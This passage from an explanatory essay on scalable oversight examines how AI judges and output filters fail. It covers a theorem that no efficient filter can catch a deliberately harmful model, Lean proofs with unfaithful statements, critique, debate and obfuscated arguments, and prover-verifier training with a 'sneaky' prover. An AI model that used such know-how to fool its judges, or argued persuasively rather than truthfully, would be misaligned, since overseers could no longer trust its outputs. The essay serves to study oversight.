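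The difference was more striking for code. Models that judged the correctness of programs with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The tests checked for requirements that the task had never stated. If a developer used one of these suites as the judge, its true accept rate would be very low, even though the model that wrote it was a fairly good judge.

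The most common mistake on the lists was leaving something out, which is also the hardest mistake to catch. A reviewer can see a word that shouldn't be there, but she has to think of a missing word herself. When Chen and colleagues planted errors for models to find, the models detected wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. Where nobody has a full list of candidates, a reviewer can refute "nothing is missing" with one example but can't prove it with examples, and the same is true of "this plan hides nothing".

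These models answered without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, its gap on the word lists fell from 0.259 to 0.008. Reasoning was less reliable for writing tests, where it cut Claude Opus's gap from 0.274 to 0.096 but did not reduce GPT-5.1's. This is probably because the word task gives the model a short rule to apply to each word, while a programming task requires it to work out from a description what every correct program should do. Marking guides for essays and plans are more like the programming task.

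### What no filter can guarantee

None of these experiments involved outputs designed to fool the judge. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about that case for output filters, which are judges that see a prompt and a model's answer and decide whether to let the answer through.

The theorem states that for every language model there is a second model, which takes about as long to run, and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful. No efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model it oversees, so the problem isn't just that a weak judge is facing a strong generator. (A separate theorem by Ball and colleagues, about filters that see only the prompt, does require the filter to be significantly faster than the model.)

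The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can set quickly but nobody can solve without a certain amount of computation. "Efficient" means the filter runs in polynomial time, as in the definition of P, so it can't break the cryptography.

If such a filter accepts 90% of the harmless model's outputs, it will also accept about 90% of the harmful model's, so its true and false accept rates are practically the same. Christiano's rule of sending back whatever is unclear doesn't solve this, because the filter would send back both models' outputs equally often.

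Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't achieve safety with filters outside the model. That goes further than the theorem, which shows only that a harmful model and a matching definition of harm exist. The theorem rules out a filter guaranteed to work for every model, but a filter might still catch most of the harmful outputs that real models produce. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their theorem about prompts may be contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, in which thieves took more than $60 million.

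Judging whether a number is a semiprime can be much harder in the worst case than in the ordinary one. About 88% of very large whole numbers are divisible by at least one of the 25 primes below 100, so the judge can find a prime factor in at most 25 divisions. She then divides by that factor and runs one quick test to see whether the result is prime. If it is, the number is a semiprime, and otherwise it isn't. She has no feasible way to judge the product of two 1,000-digit primes, but such products are rare unless someone makes them deliberately.

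Worst-case results therefore matter most when something pushes the generator towards outputs that are hard to judge. A malicious author would do this deliberately, and optimization pressure could do it without anyone intending it.

### Sorting tasks by their witnesses

For any task, a supervisor can ask whether short witnesses can show that good outputs are good, that bad outputs are bad, both or neither.

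| Output | Witness that it is good | Witness that it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| A number that is supposed to be a semiprime | Its two prime factors | A different factorization, or a proof that it is prime |
| A claim that a firm's vans can make all of tomorrow's deliveries on time | A set of routes that does it | None in general |
| A program that is supposed to have no security holes | None in general | A working attack |
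| A proposal for economic policy | None | None |

Christiano's rule works best in cases like the deliveries, where the judge can ask for the routes and reject any claim that comes without them. She may reject some true claims, but she won't accept a false one as long as she checks the routes properly.

She can reject the program if she sees an attack, but otherwise she knows only that nobody has shown her one. Leike hoped to obtain alignment research without any flaws that people would confirm if someone pointed them out, so a judge of that research faces the same problem. AI critics could help look for flaws, but a judge who accepts the research still relies on them to have found every serious one.

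Economic policy is harder to judge because even professional evaluators disagree about what a good result would be. Leike doubted that anyone has a good system for determining which policies are good.

A witness can exist without being useful to the judge. The generator may not know it or may withhold it. It may also take too long to check, as when a supervisor has ten minutes to judge a proof that would take an expert a week to follow.

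An essay or a plan usually contains several of these tasks. In a business plan, a judge can confirm or refute the arithmetic by redoing it. A supplier's quote is enough to show that cheaper materials are available. The judge can refute the claim that the plan overlooks no serious risk, but cannot prove it. No short piece of evidence will settle whether the business is worth starting.

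## Asking for outputs that are easier to judge

A supervisor who can't judge an output by itself can ask for additional material, as the judge of the delivery claim did when she asked for the routes. For a theorem, she can ask for a proof that a computer can check. For an essay or a plan, she can ask a model to point out flaws or have two models argue over it. She still answers yes or no, but often to a different question from the one she started with.

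### Proofs that a computer can check

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and their proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and a few standard axioms. This check requires no understanding of the subject, and it doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether any human could follow it.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics, all produced by an unreleased model. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had come with Lean code, over a sign error. The error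 invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but it can't check whether that statement is what the mathematician meant. Xena gives the example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

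That mistake would do little harm, because the kernel would reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that leaves the statement true is more dangerous. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (such as the numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included) reaches a maximum on it. One faulty version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point, which makes the statement false and therefore unprovable. Another reverses the order of the claim, so that it requires only that for every point there be some point where the function is at least as high, rather than a single point where it is at least as high as everywhere else. The function at any point is as high as itself, so the kernel would accept a very short proof, and the user would have a certificate for a trivial statement instead of the theorem.

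A person therefore still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what she meant. How hard that is depends on how much she has to read. One of OpenAI's results concerns the Riemann zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are spread out. It rules out zeros of the function in a region where nobody had done so before. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that the result's formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check.

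The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is at the other extreme. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. When the Xena post was written, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. According to the post, the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's code proved the theorem. This is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition would often make such an intricate theorem false, but it wouldn't help against a mistake that made the theorem trivial.

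Lean code can be correct without proving the paper's main theorem. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with code, the code does not even state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but anyone who accepted every manuscript with valid Lean code would have accepted about 38 main results that Lean had not checked.

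A user can avoid most of these problems by writing the statement herself before asking for a proof. She then has to judge the statement only once, and the kernel can check every attempted proof, even if there are a million. Accept-or-reject judgments are enough here because the kernel is almost perfect and doesn't become less reliable as the search gets longer.

When a model also writes the statement, the user has to judge each statement separately. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Lean accepted 198 of their own agent's translations as valid code, but human reviewers confirmed that at least 54 of those differed in meaning from the originals. Most of the agent's success in producing valid code came from reading Lean's error messages and trying again, but nearly half of the translations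 gained this way failed the test of meaning.

Newer models made far fewer mistakes. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it translated without tools. Two AI models then reviewed the newer models' 54 rejected translations and found real translation errors in only 4, so GPT-5.2's rejections had become a poor guide to translation quality.

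The kernel is software and can also have bugs. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, writes that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, so that users can check the same proof with several programs that are unlikely to share a bug. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it is consistent, assuming that set theory is. The official kernel checked this proof, so con-leche isn't completely independent of it. In *Riemann con leche*, con-leche's creator, Breitner (2026), recounts how mathematicians used it to help check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

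Users also need to check for extra axioms, which the mathematician Terence Tao warns can make a proof worthless. Checking can take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the Xena post describes having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile it.

As with Wentworth's fridge, most of what people want from AI has no formal statement. This is a more serious limit than software bugs and expensive computers, which are manageable. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) gives the example of the claim that a drug target is promising, which nobody knows how to state formally. A supervisor judging an essay or a business plan needs a different kind of help.

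### Critiques

The overseer can ask a model what is wrong with the output. She then judges whether a flaw the model names is real and serious enough to reject the output. This relies on Christiano's view that people can easily confirm a flaw once somebody points it out.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tried this at OpenAI in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained language models to write critiques of summaries, using human-written critiques as examples. Human evaluators who read these models' critiques found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even though their own summaries were harder to criticize.

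Saunders and colleagues also compared three abilities in the same model: generating good answers, discriminating between good and bad ones, and critiquing, or putting flaws into words. To use invented numbers, suppose a model can tell that 90 out of 100 bad summaries are bad, but can name a flaw that people confirm in only 60 of those. For the other 30, the supervisor has to trust the model's judgment without a confirmed flaw to support it. Saunders and colleagues found signs of such a gap, since even large models seemed able to detect problems that they couldn't or didn't put into words.

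This matters for the argument from classifiers because the model in the example would get credit for all 90 summaries in a classification experiment, although a person could check its reasons for only 60.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that when experiments test ways to help judges, most measure only whether the judges correctly accept or reject a solution, not whether they find what is wrong with it. Their datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, and most include experts' notes on where the errors are. One part contains arguments that have the correct verdict on whether a program works but misidentify its errors. Anyone who checked only the verdicts would approve all of them. A judge who rejects a bad plan because of an imaginary flaw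 may well accept the next bad plan if nothing in it looks wrong.

A plan may still be flawed even if an accurate critic finds nothing wrong with it. Suppose that 100 out of 300 plans have a serious flaw, and a critic finds it in 80 of them and never raises a false alarm. Of the 220 plans that the critic doesn't object to, 20 are still flawed, so the risk has fallen from 33% to about 9%. This calculation requires knowing that the critic catches 80% of flaws. Datasets like those of Recchia and colleagues can help to measure this rate, although it could be much lower for flaws that no expert has noticed.

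Asking for critiques therefore replaces one difficult verdict with a series of easier ones, except when the critic finds nothing.

### Weak critics of strong models

The critic doesn't have to be as capable as the generator. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) argues that a weak model can be a useful critic even if it is a poor labeller or judge. For example, it might suggest that an argument leaves out a condition without knowing the right answer. The strong model can then work out the details.

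In the first experiment, a strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticized the answer, and the strong model revised it. Neither model received any training. The table shows how often the strong model was right with a single attempt and how often at least one of 16 attempts was right, which is called coverage.

| Test | Strong and weak model | One attempt, without critique → with critique | Sixteen attempts, without critique → with critique |
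|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Phi-4 14B and 3.8B | 50.5% → 52.0% | 83.8% → 90.4% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | Phi-4 14B and 3.8B | 61.6% → 72.1% | 77.8% → 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3 8B and 1.7B | 71.7% → 75.0% | 86.7% → 90.0% |

The weak model could solve only 40% of the mathematics problems alone in one attempt, so it was helping with problems it often couldn't solve. But there were only 60 problems, and the gain on one attempt amounts to two of them. The gains in science were mostly in coverage, which helps only someone who can pick out the right answer.

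It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from the content of the critiques, because the criticized model got to revise its answer and the comparison model didn't. To test the effect of quality, Jin and colleagues reused critiques that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one, where they could find any. With these bad critiques, coverage on IFEval after 16 attempts was still 88.0%, so most of the gain over the 77.8% baseline remained. On the science questions, bad critiques eliminated the gain. The content of the critiques probably mattered a lot for science but much less for following instructions, where the model may have mostly needed a second attempt.

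Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to give, without a critique, the answers they would have given with one. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed close to that. On held-out science questions, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

They present this as a way to supervise a model when nobody can provide reliable verdicts. Weak critics can improve an output without judging it, but the method keeps a critique for training only if the revised answer is correct, so it still needs a reliable yes-or-no judgment of each revised answer.

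### Debate

A critic can be wrong, and the AI that produced the output may have a good reply. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

Suppose a supervisor wants to know whether a 200-page business plan accounts for all its major costs. One debater says that it does, and the other says that it leaves out refrigerated storage. The first replies that storage is in the table on page 140. The supervisor settles the dispute by reading that one page, then declares a winner. Developers reward the winner in training, so each debater learns to look for the weakest point in the other's case and to avoid claims that its opponent could refute. Developers hope that lying will be harder than exposing a lie.

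Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported this with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time can settle questions in NP if someone gives her a proof short enough for her to check. If two debaters play perfectly, she can settle any question in a larger class, PSPACE, which contains the questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player in a long board game can force a win. Writing down a reply to every possible sequence of moves would take far too long, but two perfect players could play one game, and the judge would need to know only the rules to see who won.

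PSPACE includes coNP, so in theory debate can settle questions like "is this plan free of hidden flaws?", where a "yes" may have no short proof. A perfect opponent would find any flaw, so if it found none, there would be none. Real models are not perfect opponents, and the theorem doesn't establish how good they would have to be.

In the first experiment, two programs argued for different readings of a handwritten digit by taking turns to reveal pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge could not.

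| Judge | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier that sees 6 pixels | 59.4% | 88.9% |
| Image classifier that sees 4 pixels | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| Language model that hasn't read the story | 48% | 76% |
| People who haven't read the story | 60% | 88% |

These are large gains, but in every row the judge lacked information and the debaters supplied some of it. A supervisor of a stronger model often has the whole plan in front of her but can't understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both situations in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate worked better than having a single AI argue for an answer assigned at random. But it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. On other tasks the results were mixed.

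Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used debate in weak-to-strong training in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Two copies of a strong model argued about each item, and weak models learned to label the items with the help of the arguments. Lang and colleagues combined the judgments of several weak models because a single one had trouble using long arguments. The strong model then trained on the resulting labels and did better than it did with ordinary weak labels. This is evidence that debate can produce a better judge, but the tasks came from the same family of language benchmarks that Burns and colleagues used, so the study doesn't show that the result extends to free text.

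Recchia and colleagues expect that debate may work less well on harder questions, because debaters might rely on hunches they can't fully explain. Judges could then start making random mistakes, which would be a nuisance. Or debaters on both sides could increasingly win with false claims, and training would then reward persuading the judge instead of being correct. Accuracy alone wouldn't show which was happening.

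### Arguments with an error that nobody can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described another difficulty in 2020, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater knows which, so the honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

Suppose the argument has 100 steps and exactly one is wrong. If the judge checks one step at random, she has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. She could reject any long argument that the other side calls mistaken, but then she would also reject equally long arguments for true conclusions. An argument can also probably be wrong even when every step is likely to be right. If each of the 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%.

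*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules to deal with this. One model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover can then dispute one of those estimates, and the debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something the judge can check. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, so it doesn't need to find the mistake.

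Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win this game without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The main assumption is that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion much. The 100-step argument violates this assumption, because raising each step's chance of being right from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that all of them are right from 37% to 90%. The new rules therefore suit arguments in which several lines of evidence support the conclusion, and help much less with long arguments in which every step must be right. The result about honest debaters is a theorem, and it doesn't show whether models trained this way would behave as it requires.

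Debate ends in a yes or a no, but that alone doesn't justify using classification experiments to study it. The verdict depends on how well the debaters argued and whether training made them look for real flaws, and testing the judge on a fixed set of items measures neither.

### Training models to write for their judge

Another approach trains the generator to write more clearly and gives the judge no help beyond the output itself. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They first trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They then trained a larger model, the prover, to play two roles. They rewarded it for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it played the helpful role, and for incorrect solutions that did so when it played the sneaky role.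 They then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

Training on the sneaky solutions made the verifier harder to fool, and the helpful solutions became easier to follow. People who had little time to check a solution also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work, even though only the small verifier model had checked solutions during training.

Of all these methods, this one demands the most of the judge, who has to read a complete solution and decide whether it's correct. It is also the closest to the original argument, because the judge gives only one verdict on one output. But Kirchner and colleagues knew the right answer to every problem and used those answers to reward the prover and train the verifier. For plans that nobody can evaluate, developers would have to train the model on easier tasks and hope that it still writes clearly on the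 harder ones.

### What a demand for evidence excludes

A judge who insists on evidence also turns away good outputs that come without it. If she had accepted only those OpenAI manuscripts that had Lean code, she would have avoided the three that OpenAI withdrew, but she would have rejected roughly 400 papers to do so. If all the others were correct, her true accept rate would have been about 45%. (Some of the others may be wrong as well. Leech and colleagues report that 14 more needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.)

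In mathematics, this drawback may be temporary. OpenAI plans to add more Lean proofs as it obtains them, so a paper that fails the test today could pass it later. Asking for evidence also gives developers a reason to produce it. As models get better at writing formal proofs, a missing proof becomes a better reason for suspicion.

Training a model to be clear can also make it less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained only to get the right answer solved more problems than one that also had to convince the verifier, but its solutions were harder for people to check. Reddy M and Karmakar call this loss a "legibility tax" and point out that a format that is easy to check may leave out valid ideas that are hard to formalize. For instance, a doctor may correctly suspect an illness before she can explain why, and a supervisor who rejected every unexplained suspicion would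 reject the correct ones along with the bad guesses.

How much of this loss is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Someone choosing a product name has little reason to demand evidence. But if she is deciding whether to give an AI system control of a power station, and she can do without the system, she has good reason to reject a safety argument that nobody can check, even a correct one.

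## Measuring a judge on outputs it is given

Before relying on a judge, a supervisor needs to know how often it is wrong. In the simplest test, she obtains a trusted label for each output in a fixed batch, has the judge accept or reject every output without seeing the labels, and counts its mistakes. Researchers often summarize the result as a single figure, accuracy. Accuracy is enough to rank classifiers on one benchmark, but it is a poor guide to what will happen when someone uses a classifier.

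### When good outputs are rare

Let g be the share of the generator's outputs that are good, t the judge's true accept rate and f its false accept rate. A share gt of all outputs are good and accepted, and a share (1 − g)f are bad and accepted. So

precision = gt / (gt + (1 − g)f)

The judge of the orders program had t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, which gave it a precision of 90% on a balanced batch. If only one output in a hundred is good, then out of 10,000 outputs the judge accepts 90 of the 100 good ones and 990 of the 9,900 bad ones, so its precision is 90/1,080, or 8.3%. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases. A judge that rejected everything would have an accuracy of 99% on the second batch.

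The share of good outputs can easily be this low when the problems are hard. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which AI and then human experts screened 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The experts counted 13 as addressed, eight of which already had solutions in the literature. If a generator had offered one solution to each problem and 13 were good, the judge above would have accepted about 12 good solutions and 69 bad ones. Stronger generators succeed more often, but people then give them harder problems.

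The balanced datasets that Burns and colleagues used are suitable for comparing students because guessing scores 50% on every task. But accuracy on a balanced test doesn't determine the two accept rates, so it can't show what a classifier's precision would be on other data. All four judges in this table would be 90% accurate on a balanced test.

| True accept rate | False accept rate | Precision if half are good | Precision if 1 in 100 is good |
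|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 83% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 8.3% |
| 81% | 1% | 99% | 45% |
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

PGR has the same limitation when researchers calculate it from accuracy. A student might close half the gap by accepting more good outputs or by accepting fewer bad ones. When good outputs are rare, only the second change raises precision much.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by Youden's J, which is t − f, for comparing how often different models pass a task or break a rule. Their reason is that accuracy and precision depend on the mix of outputs. Someone who wants to use the accepted outputs needs t, f and an estimate of g, because J is 0.8 for every judge in the table. If one output in a hundred is good and t is 0.9, a precision of 90% requires a false accept rate of about 1 in 1,000.

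### The rates depend on who wrote the outputs

The formula is harder to use because t and f depend on the generator as well as the judge. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, had a false accept rate of 32% on mathematics solutions by a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% on those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared the generators on the same problems, so the difference did not arise merely because the stronger model had failed on different ones.

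They attribute this to the kinds of errors models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice without solving the problem. Strong models are more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently from the mistake.

A stronger generator also makes fewer errors, so its accepted outputs may still be better overall. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of good solutions from both models, and that half of the weak model's solutions are good, compared with 90% of the strong model's. Keeping only the accepted solutions might then raise the share of good ones from 50% to 75% for the weak model, but only from 90% to 91% for the strong one. A supervisor who had tested the judge on the weak model would expect it to improve the strong model's outputs far more than it does.

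Problem difficulty mostly affects the true accept rate. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder, while their ability to reject wrong ones showed no clear trend. An average over easy and hard problems would hide the decline in the true accept rate. Judges often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are given, so a judge that gets a hard problem wrong may reject a correct solution. On hard problems, 39% of wrongful rejections involved such a mistake.

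These differences can also mislead someone who uses a judge to measure a generator. The share of outputs that a judge accepts is gt + (1 − g)f, which usually isn't g. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a smaller set of outputs that the judge also reviews, then estimating t and f from that set. Solving for g gives the correction:

g = (share accepted − f) / (t − f)

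*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this correction on exam questions. Mistral Large read the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, without their final answers, and judged whether the reasoning led to the right answer. In biology, it accepted 75% of Gemma's good responses and 65% of its bad ones. For Qwen, the rates were 99% and 60%. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but appeared 12.7 points less accurate based on the judge's raw verdicts. Correcting both models' scores with the rates measured on Qwen widened this apparent gap to 33 points.

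Using each model's own rates avoids that mistake, but it doesn't help much if t and f are close together. On law questions, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma's responses, although only 33% were right. The correction with Gemma's own rates gave an estimate of 2%, with a 95% interval from 0% to 38%. (The judge may have been right to reject some responses that Fiedler counted as good, since the instructions asked for accurate reasoning and the labels recorded only whether the final answer was correct.)

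The wrong answers in a classification benchmark usually come with the dataset, so a student's false accept rate may be far lower on them than on the mistakes a strong model makes when it writes freely.

### Errors that a student learns

A judge trained on weak labels may also learn its supervisor's mistakes, and how many it learns depends on their pattern. Suppose a supervisor mislabels one program in five. If she does so at random, about 80% of the labels in any group of similar programs are right. The judge can't predict which labels are wrong, so with enough examples, the rule that best fits the labels is the true one.

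Now suppose she makes the same number of mistakes, but by rejecting every correct program longer than 300 lines. Length then predicts her mistakes perfectly. A student that learns to reject long programs fits her labels better than one that learns which programs are correct, and training on more of her labels only reinforces the mistake.

Burns and colleagues tested both extremes with questions from SciQ, a science dataset. They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that a medium-sized model computes internally for each question. The supervisor could use only some of these numbers and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's verdicts exactly, and it did little better than the supervisor. They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct ones and flipped enough at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. The student trained on these became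 much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they added random errors to the supervisor's own labels. The student removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the original supervisor.

The pattern of errors also mattered for full language models. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate, for instance by flipping the labels of the longest questions, the shortest ones or a random selection. Students trained on these sets differed widely. They learned the errors on long questions especially quickly, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

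In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added to every question a sentence stating the weak supervisor's verdict and asking what the student thought. The student could then match its training labels by copying that verdict. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

A very capable model might predict a person's verdict almost as easily as if it were printed in the question, though no real supervisor would print it there. In the main experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, which raised PGR. But Burns and colleagues expect superhuman models to be very good at imitating people, which they consider a possible major difference between their experiments and the real problem.

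Systematic errors can also ruin the test. If the supervisor in the example marks the student against her own labels, a student that has learned the truth despite her random errors will appear 80% accurate, while one that has learned her prejudice against long programs will appear perfect. The trusted labels therefore have to come from someone who doesn't share the supervisor's mistakes.

### The same task on other data

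A held-out test set normally comes from the same source as the training data, so a judge can do well on it by learning quirks of that source. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They used three datasets of human or AI preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each student, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, on one dataset with labels from a weaker teacher of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. They then tested the student on that dataset and on the other two of the same kind.

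The table shows how often the Llama models trained on a dataset called HelpSteer3 picked the preferred of two responses. Guessing would score 50%. For comparison, the last row shows a separate 8-billion-parameter model for each dataset, trained on that dataset's own labels.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
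| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Strong model trained on HelpSteer3's own labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Strong model trained on the tested dataset's own labels | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The student looked like a fairly good judge on HelpSteer3 but did little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful, the worst of 24 such transfers. On average, students trained in the standard way were 6.4 points less accurate on an unfamiliar dataset than a strong model trained on that dataset's labels.

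Weak supervision accounts for only 1.2 of the 6.4 points. The other 5.2 remained when the strong model learned from the original dataset's own labels instead of weak labels. In 22 of the 24 transfers, the student was still more accurate than its teacher. By contrast, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, report that students often do worse than their weak supervisors when the data change. Their tests also included images and text classification, which may account for the difference.

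Some of the lost accuracy may reflect differences in raters' preferences rather than errors by the judge, since a judge that learned one group's preferences perfectly would still disagree with another group's. The preferred responses in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long as those in Anthropic Helpful, and different people rated the two datasets under different rules. UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4. Le and colleagues acknowledge that prompts, writing styles and rating rules changed together, so their results can't separate these causes.

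Penalizing the student during training for moving too far from the original model's internal representations sometimes reduced the problem. It raised the score of the student in the table from 54.4% to 61.2% on Anthropic Helpful and from 75.7% to 77.6% on HelpSteer3. But a Qwen student trained this way on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below its teacher's 59.4%.

Their results also show that PGR can be unstable when the teacher and the strong ceiling score almost the same. On Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen teacher scored 71.05% and the strong ceiling 71.31%. A student that scored 73.80% therefore had a PGR above 10, although it beat its teacher by less than three points.

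A supervisor can at least test her judge on several sources. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that even this may not be enough if the datasets are fixed in advance, because they cover only a small part of what a reward model will have to score in use.

### When judge and generator make the same mistakes

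A judge is least useful when it makes the same factual errors as the generator, because it will accept answers that depend on them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Raw agreement won't do for this, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent. Goel and colleagues started from an existing measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

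similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for each model's confidence.

The study grouped 130 models by accuracy and measured how similar each model's mistakes were to those of models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study covers only models available by early 2025, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

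Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to accept or reject free-text answers from 39 others, using only the judges' own knowledge. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Across all pairs, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation arises because good models resemble good judges. With accuracy held constant, it was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. They note that they haven't shown that similarity causes the higher scores. Their ground truth is also indirect, since a model may answer a question correctly when it sees the options and wrongly when it doesn't.

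A student model also learns less from weak labels when it is similar to the supervisor that produced them. In 12 pairs of models on 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used, students improved more when their initial mistakes differed from their supervisor's. A supervisor that shares the student's mistakes mostly confirms them instead of correcting them.

The same problem limits the value of a second judge. Suppose two judges each accept 90% of good outputs and 10% of bad ones, and the supervisor uses an output only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, together they accept 81% of good outputs and 1% of bad ones, as in the third row of the earlier table. When one output in a hundred is good, this raises precision from 8.3% to 45%. If the judges always agree, the acceptance rates don't change and precision stays at 8.3%.

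### How many trusted labels a test needs

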